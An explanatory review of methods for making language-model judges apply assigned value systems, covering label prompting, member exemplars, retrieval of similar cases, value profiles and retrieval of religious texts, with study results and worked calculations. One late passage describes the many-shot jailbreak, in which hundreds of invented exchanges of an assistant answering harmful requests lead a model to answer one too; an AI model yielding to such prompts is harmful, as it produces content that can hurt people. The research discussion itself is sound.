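# Techniques for making language-model judges represent assigned value systems more faithfully

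## How judges misapply values assigned by a prompt

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, labels or ranks text in place of a human rater. Developers use judges because they can rate thousands of chatbot answers faster and more cheaply than people can. The verdict may be a score (this comment is a 4 out of 5 for offensiveness), a label ("toxic") or a choice between two responses. Whose standard the judge applies matters little when the question has a checkable answer, such as whether a program passes its tests. It matters more for offensiveness, politeness and moral wrongness, because careful people disagree about these, partly along lines of religion, politics and upbringing.

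Developers sometimes tell the judge whose values to use. An instruction might ask it to rate an answer as an observant Muslim would, or by the norms of one Reddit forum. The values in the instruction are the judge's assigned value system, and the people whose judgments it should reproduce are the target group. The simplest way to assign values is label prompting, which means naming the target group in the prompt without describing it. A label takes one line of text, but the judge has to rely on its training for everything else about the group. It may then give its own usual verdicts or a caricature of the group's.

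Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jury Duty* that judges' outputs are used to train other models and as ground truth in leaderboards, so a judge's cultural bias carries over into the next round of training.

### From verdicts to reward models

Much of that spreading happens through reward models, which give responses numerical scores. Developers first train a reward model on preferences from people or a judge, then use its scores to train another model to produce responses that score well.

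The preferences usually arrive as choices between pairs of responses, and something has to convert choices into scores. The standard tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

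Suppose 70 percent of a community prefers A, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. A judge working from a stereotype of that community might pick A 95 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.9. The judge favors the right option, but the reward model is trained on a preference about three and a half times as strong as the community's. Because only the gap enters the formula, a judge that rates every text too harshly by the same amount does no damage once its ratings become pairwise choices, but one that is too harsh about only some texts does.

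### What the judge has to match

"The values of the group" can mean several things, and a judge can represent them well in one sense and badly in another. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes between covering the range of views in a population, following one specified perspective faithfully, and reproducing how often each answer occurs among the people in question. When a prompt assigns a label such as "Catholic", the judge is asked to follow a perspective, but researchers mostly check its answers against frequencies. That check makes sense only if "what a Catholic would say" means the answers Catholics give, in their actual proportions. It could also mean official doctrine, as in a catechism or a forum's posted rules. Members may disagree with doctrine. For example, many Catholics use contraception that their church forbids, so a judge that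 reproduces their opinions on the subject gets the doctrine wrong. Measurement cannot determine which target a developer should choose.

Combining answers from different groups can also hide a model's errors. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose between two options. Option A appeals to 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. A model that swaps the two groups' answers is badly wrong about both groups but still gets the overall 50–50 split exactly right.

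### Measuring the match

Distribution match is the agreement between the spread of a judge's answers and the spread of the group's. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, measured it with the earth mover's distance, or EMD. Picture each spread as heaps of earth on the K points of a rating scale. The distance is the least work that turns one set of heaps into the other, counting work as the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. On an ordered scale the calculation is easy: go along the scale from the bottom, keep a running total for each side, and add up the gaps between the totals. The distance cannot exceed K − 1, which it reaches when one side puts everything on the lowest point and the other puts everything on the highest. The score

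s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

therefore runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. Mistaking "not offensive at all" for "very offensive" costs four times as much as missing by one point.

Occhipinti and colleagues illustrate the score with a Reddit comment that swears about politicians who regulate women's bodies. Raters placed it on a five-point scale from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive). The judge was Meta's Llama 70B, and its spread is its probability of answering with each letter.

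| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge, no profile | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Judge, man's profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Without a profile, the judge's running totals from A to D are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. The men's are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The gaps between them are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, which add up to an EMD of 0.97 and make s about 0.76. When the prompt includes a line identifying the rater as a man, the judge's totals become 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99. The gaps then add up to 0.35, and s rises to 0.91.

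The label worked for this comment, but only four men rated it, and s could have changed by as much as 0.06 if one of them had moved his answer by a single step. One item can't show whether a technique works, so the averages over thousands of items are what matter.

How well the judge matched women's ratings of the same comment depends on the measure. Two of the four women answered A, one answered C and one answered E. With a woman's profile, the judge put 84 percent of its probability on A. Mode match counts this as correct because it checks only whether the judge's top answer is the group's most common answer. On distribution match the judge scores 0.67, hardly better than the 0.64 it would have scored with no profile, because it put very little probability on the answers of the two women who found the comment offensive to some degree. Similarly, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral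 Judgment* (2026) reports that in moral dilemmas, larger models agreed with people more often about which action to prefer, but higher agreement did not guarantee a closer fit to the proportions of people choosing each action.

A judge can score well on distribution match without any information about a group by spreading its answers across all five options, because that spread overlaps with almost any group's answers. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated their comparisons with mode match.

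### What a label does to the verdicts

The whole study covered 23 open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) from five families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning that after the initial training on text, their developers trained them to follow instructions and behave as assistants. Most judges are models of this kind. The models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. The 7,210 texts also had 43,402 ratings from 971 people who had stated their gender, age, race and education. Each model rated each text without a profile and again with profiles naming one or two of those attributes.

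This evidence is about predicting ratings, and nobody trained a model on these judges' verdicts. A race or a university degree is also not a value system. But the technique tested is the same one developers use to assign values, which is to name them in the prompt without further detail.

With no profile, the instruction-tuned judges came closest overall to White raters and to college-educated raters. Gender made almost no difference. The average gap in s between White and Black raters was 0.047, but its size is unreliable because there were fewer Black raters, and having fewer ratings lowers the score by itself. When the researchers kept a single random rating per group for each text, the gap shrank but remained. The pattern was also weaker for offensiveness, where nine of the twelve judges came closest to raters with a high-school education or less. Even so, a judge without a profile is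 not a neutral starting point, and it may start further from religious value systems. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that assistant models converge on Western, secular-rationalist values, although that work mostly examined what models say when asked, not how they grade other people's text.

Adding a label had almost no effect on average. Five of the twelve instruction-tuned judges moved closer to the groups they were supposed to represent, five moved further away and two did not move. But the effect differed by group. Labels brought the judges closer to White raters and men, and took them further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. The largest drops were on offensiveness, where naming Black raters lowered s by 0.074, naming Asian raters or women lowered it by 0.035, and naming Black women lowered it by 0.087. On politeness, s did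 not fall for any minority group.

The labels made the judges exaggerate two group differences and reverse a third. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters judged the Reddit comments 0.052 more offensive than raters as a whole did. Their label raised the judges' ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times the real difference. Women rated the comments almost exactly at the overall average (+0.003), but their label raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails 0.027 less polite than average, but their label made the judges rate the emails 0.029 more polite.

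The overshoot of 0.028 seems too small to fully explain the 0.074 drop in match. Even without a label, the instruction-tuned judges tended to rate the comments as more offensive than people did, so a label that raised their ratings could move them further from the human ratings even when the increase was the right size. Across judges and profiles, the more a label raised offensiveness ratings, the more match fell (the correlation was −0.93). For politeness, judges rated the emails lower than people did, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.58, so raising the ratings improved match even though only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the direction in which the group really differed. A label can therefore improve the score for reasons unrelated to the group it names.

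Using a larger model does not seem to solve the problem. Larger models matched every group better before a label was added, but the effect of the label had essentially no relation to model size. Rewording the prompt as an interview in which the rater introduced themselves did not help either. With that wording, the average effect on instruction-tuned judges turned negative for all sixteen groups. Base models, trained only to predict text, moved toward every group on average, which suggests that instruction-tuning is the likely cause. All three tasks were in English, and none of the 23 models ranks among the strongest of 2026.

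### Wrong considerations and wrong strength

A judge's rating can differ from the group's for different reasons. The judge may weigh the wrong considerations, such as treating a text as a matter of purity when the group treats it as a matter of fairness. Or it may weigh the right considerations but react too strongly or too weakly. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026), a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the first an orientation error and the second a calibration error, and offers a way to tell them apart.

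Chun scored 3,032 social-media comments, which people had rated for hatefulness, on six dimensions (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralize about. For each of 50 categories of people discussed in the comments, Chun estimated six weights for how strongly each dimension predicts the human ratings, then did the same for each judge's ratings. Orientation fit is ½(1 + cos θ), where θ is the angle between the human weights and the judge's when each set is treated as a vector. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Calibration error is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of weights.

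An invented example shows why both numbers are necessary. Suppose people give equality a weight of 0.6, purity a weight of 0.2 and the other values zero. A judge that doubles every weight, to 1.2 and 0.4, has a perfect orientation fit of 1 and a calibration error of 0.26. A judge that swaps the two weights has an orientation fit of 0.8 and a calibration error of 0.23. Calibration error alone would therefore favour the second judge, even though it reverses people's priorities. Halving the first judge's scores corrects them completely, but no rescaling can correct the second judge's. Chun recommends adjusting the scores afterwards for calibration errors, and either category-specific evidence or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data) for orientation errors. The poster reports no trial of these proposals.

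*Moral Orientation and Calibration* reports that, across 40 judges and 522,292 observations, judges differed least from people when orientation was good and calibration error was low. Thirteen judges looked sound on both measures at the median, but 12 of them had at least one category in which orientation failed while calibration error stayed low. Among closed commercial models, these failures clustered in politics, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to assign political values.

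The claim that the two errors are easier to separate in models than in people seems weakly supported. It rests on the slope of the line relating them, which is flatter for models (−0.27) than for people (−1.32). But that line accounts for 76 percent of the variation among models and only 56 percent among people, so in one sense the two errors go together more reliably in models. The poster establishes a useful distinction between the errors, but it doesn't test whether assigned values produce either one, because Chun told the judges to apply their own moral judgment.

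Lee and colleagues tested judges with assigned perspectives and found errors of both calibration and orientation. They asked six judges that can read images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate 626 generated pictures of American and Chinese food, clothing and buildings with no persona, as an American, and as a Chinese person. They compared these ratings with those of five human raters from each country. The judges were poorly calibrated because they rarely used the bottom of the five-point scale. On the 213 pictures that American raters placed at 2 or below, the judges gave ratings that low between 10 and 24 percent of the time, and the most effective American persona raised this only to between 22 and 27 percent. The orientation error was a lean toward one country's norm. With an American persona, five of the six judges still rated the Chinese pictures closer to the Chinese consensus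 than to the American one.

The personas helped somewhat. The judges' average error was 0.81 points when the persona matched the culture in the picture and 1.09 when it did not. A detailed persona helped little more than a bare one. The useful result is that the personas did not remove the judges' lean entirely. Its direction is weak evidence about these models in general, because Lee and colleagues chose many pictures to divide the two countries' raters. The study also had only ten raters.

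A judge can also make an orientation error while reaching the correct verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and colleagues (2026) found that, on 500 moral scenarios, models often chose the same label as the human majority but gave different grounds for it, placing different emphasis on considerations such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and desert. A model's stated grounds may not be what produced its label. If they are, the model could disagree with people in cases where its grounds and theirs support different labels.

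### When a model estimates a group better than people do

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that for some purposes a model is the best available estimator of what a group thinks, better than a person from outside the group and sometimes better than a person from inside it.

Their argument is statistical. Take the share of women who would find a certain comment toxic. No individual woman knows that number. She can report her own reaction, which is one draw from a varied population, or she can guess the share, in which case the guess reflects her own slant and her own acquaintances. If one averages k such estimates, the expected squared error is

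bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

where V is the variance of a single estimate and γ is the correlation between different estimators' errors. Extra people shrink the last term and nothing else. With only one or two people, variance dominates. A model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its error consists almost wholly of bias, and it wins whenever that bias is smaller than the people's noise.

Amin and colleagues asked people and models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 other people from the group in question had given their own verdicts on each comment. For all three groups, a single answer from a GPT model had a lower error than a single person's estimate. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts.

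The advantage shrinks in the cases where a developer most needs it. On a second set of ratings, of chatbot conversations, the model's error rose steadily as the group became more specific, and it was generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's reactions would differ from comment to comment. Turning on step-by-step reasoning could make a model's predictions worse, because the model shifted from estimating how many people would object toward applying a definition of toxicity. Amin and colleagues warn against applying the result to political or cultural values without new validation.

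Three differences between the studies help reconcile this with the damage that Occhipinti and colleagues found. First, Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues told the model that it was a member of the group. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) in which models described a spread of opinion more accurately than they acted it out. Second, the target differed. A percentage captures the whole spread of answers to a yes-or-no question, but an average on a five-point scale leaves most of the spread out. The four men and four women who rated the Reddit comment, for example, had identical average ratings. Third, the studies used different comparisons, and a judge with a label may do worse than the same judge without one but still do better than a stranger's guess.

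Label prompting is the baseline for every more elaborate remedy because it needs no data from the group and takes seconds to try. But it can be easy to beat. On offensiveness, deleting the words that name Black raters from the prompt improves the average match with those raters by 0.074, so a remedy also has to outperform the judge with no label.

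## Showing the judge examples of members' judgments

An exemplar is a real judgment by a member of the target group, placed in the prompt. It gives the judge some evidence about the group, whereas a label only names it. The judge reads several exemplars and then rates a new text in the same way. Developers call this few-shot prompting. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so developers can use the same model for a different group by swapping the exemplars.

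Examples may matter more than the rest of a prompt. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) split the prompts that make a base model behave like an assistant into instructions, formatting and examples, and found that removing or altering the examples harmed that behavior the most. However, the study tested general assistant behavior, and the evidence on values is more mixed.

### From a member's judgment to the judge's verdict

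The developer first collects judgments from real members. Members can score a text, choose between two responses or report no preference, and the format affects how much they agree. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, experts who scored 300 product ideas disagreed substantially on fine-grained scores but agreed more on coarse selections. An example based on a coarse choice is therefore more likely than one based on a fine-grained score to represent the group rather than one member.

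Next the developer chooses which judgments to show, either at random, by taking an equal number of each verdict, or by taking the past cases most similar to the new one. Each example appears in the prompt as a text followed by the member's verdict, with or without the member's reasons. The new text comes last, in the same layout, with the verdict left blank. The developer can take the judge's most probable answer as the verdict, or use the probabilities of all the answers to predict how the group's verdicts are distributed.

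When the judge represents a group rather than one person, the developer must also choose how to present the members' judgments. Mixing several members' judgments in one prompt needs only one run, but the examples may contradict each other. Writing one prompt per member and pooling the judge's verdicts preserves disagreements between members but needs a separate run for each.

### A test on 32 people

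*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested exemplars on a judge's usual task, choosing between two chatbot replies. It modelled individuals rather than groups, and did not use the judge's verdicts to train another model. Of the 32 trained annotators, 21 judged which reply was more helpful and 21 judged which was more harmless, with ten people doing both tasks. Each person made 100 judgments per task and could answer "neutral". The exemplars were drawn from 40 of a person's judgments, and the judge had to predict the other 60. It first predicted whether the person had any preference and then, if so, which reply they preferred.

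He and his colleagues also collected two kinds of extra information. The annotation software logged telemetry, meaning what people clicked on, in what order and for how long. Afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the person's own answer, averaged over four models and over prompts with one, two, four or eight exemplars. Random guessing would score 0.333.

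| Exemplar contents | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| Verdicts | 0.489 | 0.501 |
| Verdicts and telemetry | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Verdicts, telemetry and reasons | 0.469 | 0.510 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 0.505 | 0.537 |

Reasons helped on both tasks, and telemetry hurt on both, even when the prompt also included reasons. This makes sense because a reason states what the person cared about, whereas a long pause could mean interest, confusion or an interruption. He et al. gave the models raw event logs, and a summary of the same data might do less harm. However, reasons take about five times as long per item to collect as telemetry. People also give them after deciding, so they may partly be rationalizations.

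The best setup that He and colleagues recommend gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples and reasons. It matched people's harmlessness judgments 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 48.2 percent for the same model without examples. For helpfulness, the figures were 55.8 and 50.0 percent. All four models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so newer models may not show gains of the same size.

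The gains came from using exemplars by the annotator the judge was meant to represent. When He and colleagues took the exemplars from other annotators and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell from 0.477 to 0.450 on harmlessness and from 0.515 to 0.471 on helpfulness. If exemplars only taught the judge the format of the task, anyone's would have worked equally well.

But the judge did not learn much about each person. Always predicting a person's most frequent answer did about as well. He and colleagues also looked at the items on which a person departed from the majority of raters, which made up 20 percent of harmlessness items and 23 percent of helpfulness items. The judge correctly predicted the person's answer on about 36 percent of these. They correctly stress that a predictor of the consensus would score zero on these items by definition, but a random guess among three answers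 would score 33 percent.

The choice of exemplars may partly explain the problem. Where possible, half the exemplars in the first step were neutral and half were not, so the prompt didn't show how often the person actually answered "neutral". A developer who wants the judge to reproduce a group's frequencies should probably avoid balancing the verdicts or state the real frequencies in the prompt.

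People who often chose "neutral" were the hardest to model on helpfulness, where the correlation between neutral answers and accuracy was −0.89. On harmlessness it was only −0.27. People who often disagreed with the other annotators were also harder to model on both tasks (−0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness). This is a problem for minority value systems, because a judge is most useful to them where they differ from the majority. Some of the error may come from the annotators' own inconsistency. Nobody asked them to judge the same items twice, so we can't tell how accurate a perfect judge could have been.

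### From eight exemplars to hundreds

Accuracy in the same study rose between one and four exemplars and then levelled off. On harmlessness, it was 0.444 with one exemplar, 0.500 with four and 0.503 with eight. The judge was slightly less accurate with one exemplar than with none. The plateau suggests that another four exemplars of the same kind would add little, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from hundreds.

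One benefit of showing the judge hundreds of examples instead of a handful is lower sampling error. Suppose 70 percent of a community objects to a certain kind of joke, and a developer shows the judge eight randomly chosen members' verdicts on such jokes. About one time in five, no more than four of the eight verdicts will be objections, so the prompt will not show that most members object. The typical sampling error in the share of objections is 16 percentage points with eight examples and about 3 points with 200. Hundreds of examples can also cover unusual topics and exceptions that eight will almost certainly miss.

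Early chat models could read only a few thousand words at once, which ruled out prompts with hundreds of examples. By 2024, some models could read hundreds of thousands of words. That year, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, by Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested "many-shot" prompts, which contain hundreds or thousands of examples. It reported large gains over few-shot prompts on a wide range of tasks, and found that enough examples could override biases from the model's original training. The second finding is promising here because a judge's own values are a bias of this kind. But it is not established whether hundreds of examples from one religious or political group would make a judge faithful to that group.

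More examples also lengthen the prompt for every verdict, and the extra text accumulates when a judge labels thousands of responses. Researchers have tried to make better use of members' judgments by showing the judge only the relevant ones, summarizing them in words, or training a small model to interpret them.

### Retrieving similar past cases

Retrieval usually selects exemplars by similarity. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the past cases closest to the new one. (Retrieving a tradition's doctrine works the same way but searches authoritative texts instead of members' judgments.)

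A similar case may still be a poor guide, because members may disagree about it or not care. *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore also ranks past cases by stability and contrast. Each case is a user's question with several possible responses, which members have rated from 1 to 5. Stability measures how much members agree. It is minus the variance of their ratings of each response, averaged over the responses. Contrast measures how strongly members distinguish good responses from bad ones. It is the variance of each member's ratings across the responses, averaged over members.

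Suppose two members rate five responses. If both give 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, stability is 0, its maximum, and contrast is 2. If the second member reverses the order, contrast is still 2 but stability drops to −2. If both rate everything 3, stability and contrast are both 0, because the members agree but their ratings reveal no preference among the responses. SPICA ranks cases by a weighted sum of similarity, stability and contrast. It sets the weights for each group by regression, so that the highest-ranked cases are those where the group's ratings best predict its ratings of the new case.

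Chen and colleagues collected ratings from 544 Americans in four groups, made up of Democrats and Republicans split by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. GPT-4o then answered new questions with the retrieved cases in its prompt, and 120 other people from the same groups rated the answers. The study tested writing for a group rather than judging on its behalf, but the problem of choosing exemplars is the same. The table shows the change in average rating, on a five-point scale, compared with answers written without exemplars.

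| Group | Similarity only | SPICA |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Republicans liked answers written with exemplars of their own preferences, retrieved by similarity alone, less than answers written with no exemplars. SPICA turned both losses into small gains, though Democrats liked the answers from similarity alone slightly more. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the methods was not statistically significant when averaged over all groups and was barely significant among non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044). Exemplars hardly helped Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model.

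It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because the prompts differed in format too. The similarity-only prompts showed just the group's favorite response to each past question, while the SPICA prompts showed the favorite and the least favorite side by side. This contrasting format was the most effective of four in an earlier comparison that used SPICA's retrieval throughout, and a judge could use it without special retrieval.

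Selecting examples for stability favors cases on which members agree, so it makes the group look more united than it is. That may be acceptable if the developer wants the group's most common verdict, but a judge that should reproduce the spread of verdicts needs examples on which members disagree. The stability measure is also noisy, since Chen and colleagues guaranteed only two ratings per group for each case.

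### Compressing judgments into a value profile

A developer can have a model summarize the values behind a person's verdicts and show the judge that summary instead of dozens of verdicts. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) calls the summary a value profile. One model, the encoder, reads a person's ratings and writes the profile, which may include phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new item and predicts the person's rating. Sorensen and colleagues used an ordinary prompted model as the encoder. For the decoder, they fine-tuned a base model with 9 billion parameters on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

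To compare profiles, raw examples and demographic descriptions, they trained a separate decoder for each and measured how much the information reduced the decoder's average loss. The loss on one item is −log p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the rater's actual answer. For example, if a decoder with no information about the rater gives that answer a probability of 0.50, its loss is 0.69. If examples raise the probability to 0.60, the loss falls by 0.18 to 0.51. A profile that keeps 70 percent of that information reduces the loss by 0.13, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.57.

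Raw examples predicted ratings best on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 percent of the examples' information. Demographics added little, except on the political opinion survey, where they beat the profiles because they included political affiliation. A demographic label can therefore carry a lot of information for a political target group, but very little for toxicity.

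These results show what information the examples contain. An ordinary judge may not be able to extract all of it, because the decoder was trained on thousands of ratings to use each kind of information. The encoder's quality mattered too. On toxicity, profiles written by two smaller models gave no significant improvement.

A profile loses some of the information in the ratings, but people can read it. A member who disagrees with "strong belief in individual liberty" can cross it out, which nobody can do with a pattern spread over 50 ratings. The decoder's predictions also seem to depend on what the profile says. Gemini correctly matched two profiles to two sets of predictions between 80 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, although Sorensen and colleagues had picked the pairs whose predictions differed most. However, different values could explain the same ratings, so the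 encoder has to guess which ones a member holds and may guess wrong. For example, an atheist might reject a joke about a priest because it is cruel, while a devout believer might reject it because it is sacrilegious.

Developers can also use profiles to check whether a target group shares values. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into clusters, each represented by the one profile that best predicted its members' ratings. Two profiles kept 51 percent of the usable information about political opinions and 60 percent of that about toxicity. The clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives on political opinions, but on toxicity they cut across every demographic category and differed mainly in how sensitive their members were. A developer who assigns a judge "the views of women" on toxicity may therefore be naming a group with no shared view.

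A set of profiles can also represent a whole group. Sorensen and colleagues ran 100 profiles on each item to predict how often two real raters would agree. The predictions correlated positively with the real agreement rates but explained less than 20 percent of their variation, partly because those rates came from about five raters per item. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have since developed P-GenRM, a reward model that turns a person's past preferences into personas and scoring rubrics suited to different situations.

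### Training a module to read the examples

A model that wasn't trained to learn from a group's answers may do it badly. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, found that plain few-shot prompts with 15 or 20 survey answers matched a group's opinions worse than prompts with no information about the group. They suspected that the format was too unlike anything in the models' training data. The result shows that examples can make a model's answers less representative of a group, but it may not hold for current models, because the two tested (Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B) were small and are now old.

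Zhao and colleagues address this by training a separate module and leaving the language model unchanged. The language model only converts each question and answer option into an embedding. The module receives a few of these embeddings, each paired with the share of the group that chose that option, and predicts the shares for other questions. To train it, they repeatedly pick a group, hide a random part of its answers and adjust the module to predict the hidden answers from the visible ones. Once trained on many groups, the module can adapt to a new one without further training.

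They tested the module on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, always using groups it had not trained on. Given the same 15 or 20 examples, it matched opinions 7.1 percent better than the next-best method for the American groups and 8.4 percent better for the countries. The runner-up for the American groups was a language model fine-tuned to learn from examples in its prompt, which supports the idea that this kind of practice is what matters. The module also did best at predicting 18 of an individual's answers from 12 others.

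A judge faces a harder problem, because it has to rate texts that nobody has rated before. In these surveys, every group answered the same questions, so the module could learn from the training groups how opinion usually divides on each question. The American groups also overlap, so a group that is new to the module, such as college graduates, includes people who belong to its training groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the module's scores as rewards for training other models, but they tested only how well it predicts survey answers.

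### Reddit communities

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) comes closer to the task of rating new text for a real community. It contains 12,149 test items built from 6,919 Reddit communities. In the main task, a model reads a description of the community, a post and about four comments, then tries to pick the comment the community preferred. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. GPT-4o scored 39 percent and Grok-4 37 percent.

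Lin and Wei compared three ways of describing a community: basic information, a summary written by a model, and raw conversation. For every model they compared, summaries worked better than basic information, and raw conversation worked better than summaries. This fits the finding that value profiles lose some of what raw examples contain, although conversation is not the same as a set of judgments. Accuracy was markedly lower in communities with few subscribers. Exemplars could help most there, since models presumably know least about small communities, but those communities also produce the fewest judgments to collect.

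A score of 40 percent may understate the models' ability, because the correct answers are uncertain. Lin and Wei estimated each comment's upvotes and downvotes from the difference between them, which Reddit publishes, and the share of upvotes on the post as a whole. Some comments also get more votes just because they were posted early and more people saw them.

The benchmark also shows again that distribution match needs a second measure. When models predicted how support was divided among the comments, DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the real proportions on average, but its top prediction was the community's favorite only 10 percent of the time, far worse than guessing.

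### Where exemplars mislead

Real judgments can still misrepresent the group, because people who sign up for a paid study or post most on a forum may not think like other members. Chen and colleagues warn that their participants were not a representative sample of religious Republicans or any other group they studied. Adding more examples from the same unrepresentative people makes the judge more consistently wrong, so two judgments from each of 100 members are better than 100 from each of two.

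The order of the exemplars can also affect a verdict. The module in *Group Preference Optimization* avoids this problem because it is designed to ignore order, but an ordinary judge processes its prompt in sequence. He and colleagues drew only one random set of exemplars for each condition, so their results depend to an unknown degree on which exemplars were drawn and where they appeared. A developer can run the judge several times with different sets in different orders and average the verdicts. If the verdicts vary widely, the exemplars are not giving the judge a stable picture of the group.

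A judge may also copy the wrong feature. If members happened to prefer the longer response in six of eight exemplars, "choose the longer one" explains the evidence about as well as any moral principle. The judge would then make an orientation error, weighing the wrong consideration, and the error would stay hidden until the judge evaluated a long response the group dislikes. The test with other people's exemplars doesn't rule this out, because a preference for long answers can be personal too. Members' reasons should help, since they identify which feature mattered. A developer can also check for the error by lengthening or rewording a response without changing its moral content and seeing whether the verdict changes.

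Some values may conflict with what the judge learned in training. Chen and colleagues note that the safeguards built into a model such as GPT-4o may limit what any prompt can achieve. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2, before it received any information about a group, matched survey opinions less closely than an even spread over the answers did, and they suggest that safety training had pushed it toward the least harmful option. The values within a system can also conflict with each other. *PICACO* reports that models struggle to reconcile conflicting values in one prompt, such as stimulation and tradition, and follow them incompletely or with a bias.

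Hundreds of examples might overcome some of this resistance. In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that a prompt containing hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful requests could get a model to answer one too. Developers have good reason to train models against this attack, but a model that has learned to ignore long runs of examples endorsing harmful behavior might also discount the sincere judgments of a community whose values its developer considers harmful.

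## Retrieving a tradition's authoritative texts

Many traditions have written down their values in scriptures, catechisms, law codes and confessions, and a developer can give a judge these texts instead of members' verdicts. The same retrieval search that finds similar past cases can also select relevant passages for the prompt. The judge then relies less on what it learned about the tradition in training. As with exemplars, a developer can switch traditions by switching the collection of texts.

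Most of the evidence on retrieval comes from assistants that answer religious questions. The closest work on judging gives the judge passages the developers had already chosen, so it does not test retrieval.

### From a canon to a verdict

A judge applying Catholic teaching might have to compare two chatbot replies to a dilemma from *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), which tests the advice AI assistants give to religious users. Fourteen months after her mother's death, a woman wants to rework her monthly budget to pay for weekly sessions with a medium. Reply A draws up the budget, as one of the tested models did. Reply B, an invented alternative, explains that the Church rejects consulting mediums and suggests she ask her parish to say a Mass for her mother.

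The developer first chooses the canon, the texts that count as authoritative. If the canon is the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the judge can find paragraph 2116, which rejects divination, including the use of mediums. If it is a collection of saints' lives, the judge may find only stories of the dead appearing to the living, which would favor Reply A.

Next, software splits the texts into chunks short enough to search. *FARSIQA* (Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025), a system that answers questions about Islam in Persian, splits articles by paragraph and then splits long paragraphs by sentence, keeping each chunk to at most 378 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Paragraph 2116 opens by rejecting all forms of divination and names mediums in a later sentence. A split between those sentences would leave the judge with one that criticizes mediums but doesn't forbid them.

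The software then builds an index that stores each chunk's embedding, its text, and details such as the paragraph number, which the judge will use in its citation.

Searching by meaning and searching by keyword can return different passages. The woman writes mostly about money and grief, so a search by meaning may return paragraphs on prayer for the dead, which present a continuing bond with them as a good thing. A keyword search for "medium" is more likely to find paragraph 2116. FARSIQA runs both searches and merges the two lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage the score

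Σ 1 / (k + rank)

with one term for every list in which the passage appears. The constant k is usually 60. If paragraph 2116 comes first by keyword but is missing from the other list, it scores 1/61, or 0.016. A paragraph on prayer for the dead that comes first by meaning and third by keyword scores 1/61 + 1/63, or 0.032. It therefore appears in the prompt above the rule that decides the case.

A judge can search with more text than an assistant can, because it also has the replies. Searching with the words of Reply B would bring up paragraph 2116 immediately. But a search based on one reply tends to find passages that support it, so running separate searches for the user's message and for each reply is probably safer.

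The passages then go into the prompt with the woman's message, the two replies and an instruction to decide by the passages alone. Kadous and colleagues report that a page of religious guidance had less effect on a model when up to 12,000 tokens of filler text separated it from the dilemma. A judge that reads long conversations may therefore need the passages right next to the exchange it is rating.

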